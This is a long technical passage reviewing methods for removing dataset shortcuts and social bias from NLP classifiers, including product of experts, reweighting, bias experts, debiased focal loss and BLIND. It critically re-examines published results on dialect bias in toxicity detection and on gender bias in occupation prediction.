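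The 9-point gain on Adversarial SQuAD came partly from tailoring the bias-only model to that test. The model picked the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question, and the researchers had it ignore pronouns and numbers because the misleading sentences never repeat the ones in the question. Without this adjustment, the score was 48.3. The method also lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD questions from 80.6 to 75.9.

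The HANS averages combine gains on one kind of example with losses on another. Among pairs that share words in any order, the plain product raised accuracy from 49% to 81% when the correct answer was "not entailment", but lowered it from 96% to 54% when the correct answer was "entailment". An occupation classifier could change in the same way, recognising more male nurses and fewer female ones, so a debiasing result should include the rates for both groups as well as the gap between them.

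### Reweighting

Clark and colleagues reweighted the training examples by multiplying the loss on each one by 1 − b(correct answer). For two classes, this weighting produces exactly the balance between female nurses and female surgeons described earlier. Reweighting did best on HANS with BERT and made little difference on the three question-answering tests.

With three classes, the weights no longer balance. In another synthetic test, the artificial word pointed to the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled that label out. The bias-only model then gives the other two labels about 48.5% each. Among 1,000 pairs with the same word, the 30 with the label it points to have a total weight of 29, while the 485 with each of the other labels have a total of 250, so the word remains almost as informative as before. Reweighting reached 70.4% on this test, compared with 68.1% for ordinary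 training and 77.3% for the plain product.

Weighting each example by 1 / b(correct answer), where b is the bias-only model's probability, fixes this. All three totals in the example then come to 1,000. Xiong and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the plain product on HANS, scoring 68.4% against 68.1%. However, it relies heavily on a few examples. Each of the 30 rare pairs now counts 16 times as much as one of the others, so a few wrong labels among them could seriously distort training.

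The choice of weight matters just as much in a recent study. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 549,367 sentence pairs from SNLI, an older collection similar to MNLI. The bias-only model had the same design but received only the second sentence. Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting. Each example's weight is

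1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

where confidence is the highest probability that the bias-only model gives to any label, and ε is a small constant.

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The main model gave the same label as the bias-only model on 45.0% of the pairs, down from 49.85% with ordinary training. On 150 pairs with a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

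These numbers are weak evidence of debiasing. The formula uses the bias-only model's confidence whether or not its answer is correct. In the pronoun example, it would give every biography with "she" the same weight, whether it described a nurse or a surgeon, and leave the stereotype intact. Agreement with the bias-only model is also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with that model as often as the model is right, and Mathew gives the model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If the higher figure is correct, both main models already agreed with it less often than a perfect classifier would. Mathew recommends the exponent of 1.5 based on an ablation (a comparison of different settings), but labels the plot of the results "simulated".

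### Correcting the bias-only model's confidence

Developers can also correct an unreliable bias-only model before they use it. Xiong and colleagues found that the probabilities from the usual bias-only models don't match how often their answers are correct, so they added a calibration step to correct the probabilities. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number. This has the same effect as a learned-mixin with the same weight for every example, except that developers fit the number to the bias-only model's own accuracy. A more flexible version, Dirichlet calibration, adjusts the classes separately.

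They tested this on HANS and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim. Some words in FEVER's claims predict the answer, so a second test set, FEVER Symmetric, balances the pairs so that these words no longer help. Dirichlet calibration raised the plain product's accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9% on FEVER Symmetric, from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS, and from 82.8% to 84.1% on ordinary MNLI pairs. The learned-mixin already adjusts the bias-only model's confidence in its own way, and calibration lowered its accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 62.7%.

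Calibrating the bias-only model is easy if its only input is a recorded gender label. It then has one set of probabilities for women and one for men, and developers can calculate both from counts in the training data. Calibration matters more when the model receives text, such as a passage whose dialect may indicate the writer's race.

### A weak model as the bias-only model

All these methods require someone to name the bias. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this requirement. Their bias-only model was TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, and their main model was BERT-base, which has 110 million. TinyBERT received the full text and trained on the same examples as BERT-base, with the ordinary loss. They reasoned that such a small model can learn only shallow patterns, so its confident mistakes show where those patterns mislead. They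 then froze TinyBERT and trained BERT-base in a plain product with it.

Of 1,000 MNLI training pairs that the weak model got wrong with high confidence, it had labeled 46% "contradiction" and 51% "entailment". Nearly all the false contradictions had a negation such as "not" in the second sentence, and in most of the false entailments the two sentences shared at least five words. The weak model had learned the dataset's two best-known shortcuts, negation and word overlap, without being told about either.

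The product raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where the shared words point to the wrong answer. It lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 81.1% on those where they point to the right answer, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 recovered most of the lost accuracy but reduced accuracy on the first group to 41.4%. A bias-only model designed for a known bias can still work better. On FEVER Symmetric, Sanh and colleagues reached 60.0%, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reported 66.3% for a product with a bias-only model that is given only the claim.

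The method assumes that the weak model learns the bias and little else. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the misleading HANS pairs but 3% on the other HANS pairs and 28% on ordinary MNLI pairs, which is worse than guessing. Testing only on the misleading pairs would have missed this failure. The larger weak model had learned much of the real task, so training with the product led the main model to avoid the weak model's answers.

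This assumption is risky for predicting occupations, because single words such as "surgery" are both easy to learn and legitimate evidence of an occupation. A weak model would probably learn these words along with the pronouns, and training the main model in a product with it would make the main model rely less on both.

A subtle social bias can cause the opposite failure. If a stereotype depends on hundreds of faint clues, such as dialect or the mention of certain hobbies, a very small model may miss it. Its predictions then do not vary with the group, and the main model learns the stereotype as it would in ordinary training. Even when a bias is obvious, the method needs training examples that contradict it. In a synthetic test, Sanh and colleagues found that the benefit shrank when nearly every training example followed the artificial pattern, because too few examples contradicted it. The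 same problem arises with an occupation that has almost no men in it.

### One classifier per class

Jeon, Lee and colleagues argue in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) that the usual loss produces a poor bias detector. Softmax forces the probabilities to sum to 1, so a model that detects no sign of entailment or contradiction assigns a high probability to "neutral" by elimination. The sentence pair then looks biased even though it contains no shortcut. In their experiments, a model trained on all three classes together learned the shortcuts more slowly, and the real task sooner, than separate yes-or-no classifiers did.

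They therefore train one small classifier for each class, called a bias expert, which decides only whether an example belongs to that class. A weak model like that of Sanh and colleagues first supplies q, the probability it gives to the correct label. Where e is the bias expert's probability that the example belongs to its class, the loss is

−q^α · log e, for an example of that class

−(1 − q)^α · log(1 − e), for any other example

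The first line gives more weight to examples that the weak model found easy, since these probably contain the shortcut for that class. The second gives more weight to examples it found hard, so that the bias expert does not learn the shortcuts of other classes. The adjustment is mild when α is 0.2, the value used for MNLI. In its own class, an easy example with q at 0.9 has a weight of 0.98, and a hard one with q at 0.1 has a weight of 0.63. Softmax then turns the outputs of all the bias experts into one set of probabilities, which is used as b in a product with the main model.

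Jeon and colleagues' method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% with ordinary training to 72.6%, compared with 67.9% for the method of Sanh and colleagues. On FEVER Symmetric, it raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.1%. HANS accuracy was 70.0% without the weights, 68.5% without the separate classifiers and 67.9% without either.

How useful the bias experts are depends on the number of classes. On PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 58.1%, but the gain came from the weights alone, because a task with two classes is already a yes-or-no question. The same would be true of a toxicity filter with two classes. Classifying the biographies into 28 occupations would need 28 bias experts. The method still depends on a weak model to find the easy examples, so a social bias that the weak model misses will not show up in q.

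Jeon and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary examples fell on two of their three tasks, including from 91.0% to 86.8% on the paraphrase task. Their warning applies to every method of this kind: in applications such as toxicity classification, such a drop could mean more errors for the majority group.

### Comparing the words both models rely on

Every method so far gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right. This is wasteful if the main model gets them right for a better reason. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested how often that happens on MNLI and FEVER. For each example that both models classified correctly, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much each deletion lowered the score of the correct label. These drops show which words each model relied on.

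The two lists differed substantially on about a third of these examples, and on nearly half with TinyBERT on FEVER. In one case the bias-only model relied mostly on "never", while the main model also used "worked" in both sentences. Two annotators judged 1,000 of the comparisons and largely agreed with the automatic measure. Amirkhani and Pilehvar add that a different list does not prove that the main model is unbiased, since that model may rely on another shortcut.

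Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, built this comparison into the loss. For each training example they estimate how much every word contributes to each model's prediction. The similarity ρ between the two lists runs from 0, for entirely different words, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. It decides how to mix the two kinds of loss:

loss = ρ* · (product loss) + α · (1 − ρ*) · (ordinary loss)

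ρ* = ρ^(P^β)

P is the combined model's probability for the correct answer, and α and β are settings. When P is close to 1, ρ* is close to ρ, so the ordinary loss applies if the main model relies on different words. When P is close to 0, ρ* is close to 1, and the product loss applies regardless of which words the main model relies on.

On HANS, this method reached 68.1%, the same as the plain product with a weak model, but it was more accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs (82.8% compared with 81.1%). On FEVER Symmetric it reached 67.0%, compared with 65.2% without the word comparison. The standard deviations were above 2 points over six runs, so this difference could be due to chance. For FEVER, Modarressi and colleagues also went back to a bias-only model that sees only the claim, so they still had to specify the bias in advance.

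Proxies would probably defeat this check. Suppose the bias-only model relies on "she" and the main model relies on "husband". Because the two lists differ, the method treats the main model's prediction as independent of the bias and applies the ordinary loss, which rewards the use of "husband". A plain product with a gender-only model would have cancelled that word's effect. Social bias often isn't confined to a few identifiable words, which is the case where the comparison works best.

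Modarressi and colleagues reran the earlier methods from their published code and got scores that differed significantly from the published ones, so they report only their own reruns. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, likewise found that the weak-model product was particularly sensitive to the size of the model and the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. They mainly studied distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. On the challenge sets for text, the smaller models scored up to 5 points below the debiased models they imitated, so a developer should measure a debiased classifier's bias again after compressing it.

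## Tests on race and dialect in toxic-language detection

Online platforms use toxic-language classifiers to find abusive posts, but they also flag many harmless posts by Black users. One reason is that the classifiers tend to flag African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans and therefore a proxy for race. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and found that, for all five, the classifiers tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in AAE than for tweets in Standard American English.

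In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this bias with the learned-mixin, a product-of-experts method that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. They chose an ensemble method because adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from using signs of dialect, had brought only small improvements in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020).

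### The tweets and the bias-only models

Zhou and colleagues took their data from the 2018 Founta dataset, a widely used collection of English tweets. After dropping spam, they had about 86,000 tweets, of which annotators had labelled 32,000 abusive or hateful and 54,000 neither. The annotators had seen only the text of each tweet, not the author's profile or the surrounding conversation.

Zhou and colleagues looked for bias related to particular words and to dialect. For words, they compiled a list of triggers in three groups: neutral mentions of minorities such as "gay" or "Muslim", slurs (including reclaimed ones, which members of the targeted group use among themselves), and swear words. The bias-only model was a simple classifier that received only the counts of these words. For dialect, the bias-only model received an automatic detector's estimates of the probability that the tweet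 was in AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic English or something else. The main model, RoBERTa-large, read the whole tweet.

Two of the planned bias-only models predicted too poorly to be useful. The one that counted neutral identity mentions reached 63% accuracy, the same as labeling every tweet harmless, and the one that counted slurs reached 67%. Fewer than 5% of the training tweets contained words from either group. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the learned-mixin with swear words alone, with all the trigger words together, and with dialect.

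### Swear words

The learned-mixin reduced false positives on tweets with swear words, but it also reduced accuracy substantially. After ordinary training, the classifier had an accuracy of 94.2% but flagged 64.7% of the harmless tweets that contained a swear word as toxic. The learned-mixin lowered this false-positive rate to 43.7% and accuracy to 89.7%.

The test set has 12,893 tweets, so the classifier made nearly 600 more errors than before. It avoided far fewer false alarms than that. The published scores imply that at most about 250 of the 3,236 test tweets with swear words are labeled harmless, so the 21-point drop in the false-alarm rate prevented at most about 50 false alarms. The new errors are mainly missed abuse. On tweets with swear words, the F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed cases, dropped from 97.3 to 87.9 even though false alarms became rarer.

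When Zhou and colleagues put the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy returned to 94.2%, so poor training had not caused the drop. The main model had learned its share of the product. The lost accuracy had come from swear words, which are often real evidence of abuse.

There were side effects on other words too. The false-positive rate on neutral identity mentions rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. With all the trigger words in the bias-only model, the rate on slurs fell from 85.7% to 71.4%. Judging from the scores, though, the test set had only 14 harmless tweets with slurs, of which the classifier flagged 12 before and 10 after.

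Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 3,000 handwritten sentences. The toxic ones, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", rarely contain a swear word. Models trained with either word-based version of the learned-mixin detected more of this abuse than ordinarily trained models did, as one would hope of models that rely less on swearing, but all the models still did badly.

### Dialect and the race of the author

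The learned-mixin made almost no difference to dialect bias. The false-positive rate on AAE tweets fell from 16.8% to 16.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points over three runs. Overall performance did not drop.

Since dialect is only a proxy for race, Zhou and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers compared how often each classifier flagged tweets by Black and white users.

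| Per cent | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin with dialect | Random third of the data | "Hard" third of the data | Relabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on AAE tweets | 16.84 | 16.07 | 16.67 | 13.71 | 12.69 |
| Flagged, Black authors | 12.61 | 12.55 | 13.24 | 11.67 | 10.60 |
| Flagged, white authors | 7.24 | 7.50 | 8.28 | 6.36 | 6.93 |
| Gap in points | 5.37 | 5.06 | 4.96 | 5.31 | 3.67 |

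The learned-mixin narrowed the gap from 5.37 to 5.06 points, mostly by flagging more tweets by white authors. The flagging rate for Black authors fell by 0.06 points, which is less than one tweet in the sample if Black participants, about 9% of the survey, tweeted as much as everyone else. Training on a random third of the data, which is not designed to reduce bias, narrowed the gap slightly more.

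The "hard" third consists of training tweets whose labels a model kept giving a low probability during training. Training on these alone lowered false positives on AAE far more than the learned-mixin did, without using any information about dialect, and accuracy rose slightly to 94.5%. But the gap between Black and white authors barely changed, so a better result on dialect, the proxy, does not guarantee a better result on race.

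### Why the product removed so little

The loss in a product of experts is computed against the annotators' labels, whether or not those labels are right. If annotators labelled a harmless tweet toxic, the main model is trained to do the same. The bias-only model can remove only the part of their prejudice that can be predicted from dialect alone.

Suppose annotators mark 60% of AAE tweets as toxic, and 90% of the harmless AAE tweets that contain a certain expression. A perfect dialect-only model gives every AAE tweet a 60% chance of being labeled toxic. The best main model divides 0.9 by 0.6 and 0.1 by 0.4, then rescales the results to sum to 1, so it still gives a harmless tweet with that expression an 86% chance of being toxic. It cannot learn that the annotators were wrong, because nothing in the data distinguishes their mistakes from real abuse.

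There is good evidence that annotators make such mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that people were significantly less likely to label an AAE tweet offensive when told its dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' own race did not affect how they rated AAE posts, but those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that these annotators were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

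Prejudiced labels also distort the measurement. Suppose annotators wrongly labelled 30 of 100 harmless AAE tweets as toxic. A classifier that flags those 30 and 10 of the other 70 has a reported false-positive rate of 10/70, or 14%, although it has flagged 40% of the harmless tweets. A fairer classifier that didn't flag the 30 would lose accuracy on this test.

The dialect-only model was also weak. The estimated probability of AAE correlates at 0.41 with the toxic label, compared with 0.67 for the presence of a swear word. Zhou and colleagues do not give the model's accuracy, but when a bias-only model's predictions carry little information about the label, the main model trains almost as it would alone. RoBERTa takes the words themselves as input, and a reclaimed slur probably predicts the annotators' label much better than a dialect estimate does. The product leaves that association mostly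 in place. A bias-only model that used both dialect and trigger words might have removed more of it, but Zhou and colleagues tested the two separately and do not report how the word-based versions did on AAE.

Biased labels and weak dialect information can't be the whole explanation, because another method did better despite both. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, used the same tweets and the same dialect detector. Their system learns to mask parts of each tweet before classifying it. Two classifiers read the remaining text, and only one of them is told the dialect. If the one told the dialect does better, the remaining text still relates to toxicity differently across dialects, and training penalizes the system. False positives on African American English fell from 16.9% to 14.0%, while the overall F1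 score fell only from 91.7 to 91.0.

The comparison somewhat favors Chuang and colleagues. Among the saved versions of their model with a good enough F1 score, they picked the one with the lowest false-positive rate on held-out data, and their main model was the smaller RoBERTa-base. But a drop of 2.9 points compared with 0.8 suggests part of the failure comes from the learned-mixin. They also tried deleting every trigger word before training and testing, which raised the AAE rate to 18.7%.

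### Changing the labels instead

If the labels are at fault, they can be corrected. Zhou and colleagues did this automatically, assuming that a tweet should have the same label in AAE as in white-aligned English. They gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in their training data. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified its translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. One such tweet said that somebody "needs anger management" and used the n-word where the translation had "guy".

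This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels, little more than 1% of all the labels in the dataset. An ordinary RoBERTa-large trained on the changed labels had a false-positive rate of 12.7% on AAE, and the gap between Black and white authors fell to 3.67 points, both the best figures in the comparison. The F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, though some of that loss may be disagreement with prejudiced annotators, because the test set's labels were not corrected.

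The relabelling was crude, and Zhou and colleagues warn against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little of many varieties of AAE, and one of the two classifiers that judged its translations had been trained on the suspect labels. The translations sometimes replaced a swear word with a milder one, so the procedure partly measured whether a tweet sounded harmless after its wording had been softened. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong, and some of those tweets may be real abuse, possibly of other Black users.

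I expect human relabelling to do better. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators, but this assumes that those speakers would agree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities to judge 100 posts each containing a slur that their community has reclaimed. For the n-word, agreement among the six annotators was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is tiny and comes from networks of AI researchers. Still, it is hard to see which label a debiasing method should treat as correct for such posts.

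### How far the numbers can carry

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one dataset. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a second dataset, collected by searching for tweets with terms from a hate-speech database, so 83% of its tweets are toxic. On this dataset, the learned-mixin with trigger words raised the false-positive rate on swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%. Those rates equal 7/11 and 8/11, so the difference may be a single tweet. The learned-mixin with dialect lowered the false-positive rate on AAE from 24.8% to 22.9%, which is also a small change.

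The dialect labels are a detector's estimates, and the number of AAE tweets depends heavily on the probability required for a label. Zhou and colleagues gave each tweet its most probable dialect and counted 8,260 toxic tweets in AAE. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, required a probability of at least 60% and found only 1,265 AAE tweets in the same dataset, toxic and harmless together. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, prefer dialect labels from people because the detector was trained on Twitter and census data and may itself reflect stereotypes.

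The test on tweets by people of known race doesn't rely on the dialect detector, but it assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. If they don't, part of the gap in how often their tweets are flagged as toxic reflects real differences, and even a perfect classifier would produce a gap. The assumption matters less for comparing methods, since every classifier was tested on the same tweets.

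### A separate classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues also combine several models, but without multiplying their outputs. A general classifier based on BERT first labels each tweet as harmless or toxic, and a harmless label is final. If the label is toxic, the dialect detector estimates whether the text is AAE, and if so, a specialised classifier makes the final decision. This classifier starts from a version of BERT trained to predict missing words in tweets by African American authors, and is then trained on the AAE part of the toxicity data.

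Unlike the main model from a product of experts, the routing system still needs information about dialect after training. It has to run the dialect detector on every tweet that the general classifier flags, and a mistake by the detector sends the tweet to the wrong classifier.

On the Founta dataset, routing lowered the false-positive rate on AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% and left accuracy at 94.3%. This reduction is larger than the learned-mixin's 0.8 points, but it amounts to less than one tweet on average over ten runs, because only 17 of the 117 AAE tweets in the test set were labeled harmless. Halevy and colleagues saw this problem and argued against relying on false positives alone. They also compared how often each system flags the two dialects, a ratio that does not depend on the annotators. On a larger mixture of four datasets, BERT flagged AAE tweets 2.85 times as often as others, and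 the routing system flagged them 2.78 times as often. Both ratios are above the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that they cite as acceptable.

When the task was to detect hate speech specifically, routing lowered the false-positive rate on AAE from 3.5% to 0.8%, but it missed 80% of the AAE tweets labelled hateful, compared with 52% for BERT alone.

The specialised classifier learned from the same prejudiced labels. Halevy and colleagues read all 17 AAE tweets that one run of their system had misclassified and concluded that the annotators had mislabelled six of them. One of the six, which the annotators had labelled toxic, was about growing up in the ghetto on cottage cheese. Halevy and colleagues call for new or relabelled data, as do Zhou and colleagues. Garg and colleagues write that modelling alone offers no direct way to mitigate annotation bias.

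### Debiasing hate-speech detection since 2025

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, still gave African American English (AAE) text an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English text.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the methods it tested reduced bias consistently across measures and groups. It compared six established debiasing methods for BERT and three ways of prompting the newer language model Qwen3-4B, on comments that mention race, gender or religion. One of the BERT methods adds copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. With this method, swapping racial terms changed BERT's prediction by 0.5 on average, down from 3.2. But the gap in false positives between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points,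 and the gap in missed hate speech grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Instructing Qwen3-4B to be fair narrowed both racial gaps, but adding a few worked examples to its prompt widened the gap in false positives.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they penalized the model for relying on identity words. They estimated this reliance from how much each word contributed to a prediction. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in missed hate speech. However, they did not test a product of experts, and their results concern comments about a group rather than comments written in its dialect. The penalty also needs a list of words, which would be hard to draw up for a dialect.

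Platforms are moving from trained classifiers to large language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight such systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on the 300 posts with reclaimed slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators' majority vote less often than expected by chance. Disagreement among the annotators must explain some of this, but it can hardly explain the results for WildGuard, a moderation model that flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

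Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the written policy, which helped some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most, with its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But it did not get better at telling the two uses apart. The definitions lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer harmless posts but risked missing more abusive ones.

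## Tests on gender in occupation prediction and race in sentiment analysis

The main experiments on occupations and sentiment used debiased focal loss, a method closely related to the product of experts. In *Debiasing NLP Models Without Demographic Information*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) applied it to gender and race, with and without group labels. They called the version without labels BLIND and used that name as the paper's title when they published it in 2023.

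### How debiased focal loss works

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced debiased focal loss alongside their product of experts. The loss on one example is

loss = −(1 − d)^γ · log p(correct answer)

Here p is the main model's probability, and d is the probability the bias detector gives to the right answer. The setting γ controls the strength of the reweighting, and a value of 0 restores the ordinary loss. An example with d = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 when γ is 1 and 0.01 when γ is 2. For an example with d = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Raising γ from 1 to 2 therefore increases the ratio between the two examples' weights from 5 to 25.

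The weight rescales an example's gradient but does not change its target. A nurse's biography still pushes the main model towards predicting nurse with 100% probability, but less strongly. In a product of experts, only the combined prediction has to match the label, so the main model can keep its own prediction evenly split.

The choice of γ therefore matters. When γ is 1, debiased focal loss weights examples in the same way as the reweighting that Clark and colleagues tested. If 1,000 biographies with "she" describe 900 nurses and 100 surgeons, and the detector predicts the occupation from the pronoun, this gives the two groups equal total weights, 900 × 0.1 = 90 and 100 × 0.9 = 90. When γ is 2, the totals are 900 × 0.01 = 9 and 100 × 0.81 = 81, so the main model that minimizes the loss gives a woman only a 10% chance of being a nurse.

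Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a γ of 2 throughout, and neither debiased focal loss nor the product of experts was clearly better in their comparison on dataset shortcuts. On FEVER Symmetric, the fact-checking test with balanced claims, debiased focal loss reached 64.0% and the product of experts 66.3%. On the hard part of SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, debiased focal loss gained 2.5 points over ordinary training with BERT, and the product of experts gained 1.6.

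### Predicting the group or predicting success

In the original method, the detector predicts the same label as the main model but from biased features. Orgad and Belinkov's detector is instead a single linear layer that takes the main model's internal representation of the text as input. In the version with group labels, it predicts the protected attribute. In BLIND, it predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly, so training needs only the ordinary task labels.

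Orgad and Belinkov reason that the first detector makes the main model learn mostly from texts that reveal little about the person's group. This is less direct than cancelling out what gender predicts. If the detector recognises every woman from her pronoun with 99% confidence, female nurses and female surgeons get the same tiny weight. The women still include nine nurses for every surgeon, so the best prediction for "she" stays the same.

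The weights can counter the stereotype if the representation mostly reflects the person's occupation. In a job that is 90% female, the detector would then give everyone a 90% chance of being a woman. With γ at 1, each woman has a weight of 0.1 and each man 0.9, so 90 women have the same total weight as 10 men. The effect resembles training on a dataset with as many men as women in the job. How closely the real detector matched this example depends on how easily it could predict gender from the representation.

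### Results with BERT

For sentiment analysis, Orgad and Belinkov used 100,000 tweets labeled "happy" or "sad" based on their emojis. The dialect labels, AAE or Standard American English, came from the users' locations and again stood in for race. They biased the training data by making 70% of the happy tweets AAE and 70% of the sad ones Standard American English. For occupation prediction, they used the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected and kept their natural imbalance.

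In both test sets, each label had equal numbers from the two groups. The true-positive-rate gap in the table is the root mean square (the square root of the average squared gap) across labels, so large gaps count for more. The last column is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

| BERT, average of five runs | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment gap | Occupation accuracy | Occupation gap | Correlation with gender shares |
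|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86.4% | 0.136 | 0.81 |
| Focal loss with group labels | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83.4% | 0.122 | 0.60 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 0.240 | 82.6% | 0.137 | 0.69 |
| Control with random labels | 78.0% | 0.253 | 86.4% | 0.140 | 0.80 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% | 0.194 | 85% | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Projection, INLP | 75.6% | 0.196 | 85.3% | 0.131 | 0.78 |
| Projection, RLACE | 73.5% | 0.142 | 86.6% | 0.131 | 0.81 |
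| Scrubbing | not tested | not tested | 86% | 0.12 | 0.70 |

With group labels, debiased focal loss more than halved the sentiment gap but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Ordinary BERT had learned to link AAE with happiness, so it labelled AAE tweets happy too often. After debiasing, it labelled tweets in the two dialects happy equally often (an independence score of 0.000), which suggests that the remaining gap of about 12 points comes mostly from BERT classifying one dialect more accurately than the other. Weighting examples by how recognisable their dialect is did little to correct this, and the difference in precision between the dialects, summed over both labels, rose from 0.189 to 0.233.

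The projection methods work on a trained model. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the model's representations, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. RLACE removes such directions by solving an optimisation problem. Both methods need group labels. They reduced the gap more than BLIND did in sentiment analysis but made little difference in occupation prediction. Their inventors had reported larger improvements, but on unbalanced test sets.

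Scrubbing names and gendered words reduced the correlation as much as BLIND did and reduced the gap more, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding BLIND to scrubbing did not clearly improve the results further. Adding the gender detector to scrubbing lowered the correlation to 0.57 and the gap to 0.11, with 83% accuracy. However, scrubbing requires someone to know that gender is the problem and to list the words to remove.

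BERT's accuracy on occupations fell by 3.0 points with the gender detector and 3.8 with BLIND. These losses are more worrying than they look, because gender gives no clue to occupation in a balanced test set, and a classifier that merely stopped using gender should lose no accuracy. Both methods apparently also weakened BERT's use of some legitimate clues to occupation.

BLIND's lower correlation also overstates the improvement, since the errors became less stereotyped but the gap itself did not shrink. Assuming the gaps average roughly zero across occupations, the part correlated with their gender shares fell from about 11.0 to 9.5 points, while the rest grew from 8.0 to 9.9. With the gender detector, the correlated part fell to 7.3 points.

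### The control with random labels

Changing the weights of training examples might reduce bias even if the detector had learned nothing useful. To check this, Orgad and Belinkov trained a control whose detector learned random labels. Their main results table lists a sentiment gap of 0.480 for this control with BERT, nearly twice the gap after ordinary training, but the detailed results in the appendix list 0.253. The larger number is probably the sum of the control's gaps for the two labels, entered in the wrong column. The same sum for ordinary training was 0.472.

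The corrected figure weakens the evidence for BLIND. Its sentiment gap of 0.240 is only 0.013 below that of the control, which used a meaningless detector, and the standard deviation over BLIND's five runs was 0.020. The control achieved about half of BLIND's improvement over ordinary training. With DeBERTa, a newer language model, BLIND and the control both had a gap of 0.243. The gender correlation is better evidence for BLIND, which reached 0.64 with DeBERTa while the control stayed at 0.80.

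The DeBERTa result on sentiment also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. They tried values of γ from 1 to 16 and a temperature that softens the detector's confidence. Because bias and accuracy tended to fall together, they proposed choosing the settings by accuracy alone. In the first version of the paper, they chose the settings with the lowest accuracy still above 95% of the best. DeBERTa's gap was then 0.279, slightly worse than the 0.270 from ordinary training. That version reported a gap of 0.243 only when they used group labels to choose the settings, and the final version reports the same figure for BLIND.

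### Does predictable success indicate a shortcut?

BLIND assumes that a detector given no information about the task can predict the main model's success only if the text contains some simple, biased feature. Orgad and Belinkov cite an earlier argument that all simple correlations are spurious in complex language tasks. That is doubtful for biographies, some of which are easy to classify because they contain legitimate words such as "surgery". These words cause the same problem for a weak bias-only model.

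Suppose 950 of 1,000 biographies with the word "surgery" belong to surgeons, and the main model labels all 1,000 people surgeons. The detector learns to predict a 95% chance that the main model is right. With γ at 1, each surgeon gets a weight of 0.05 and each of the other 50 people gets 0.95, so both groups have a total weight of 47.5. Training would stop the main model from using "surgery", just as it would with "she". The detector has no information that could distinguish the two words, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

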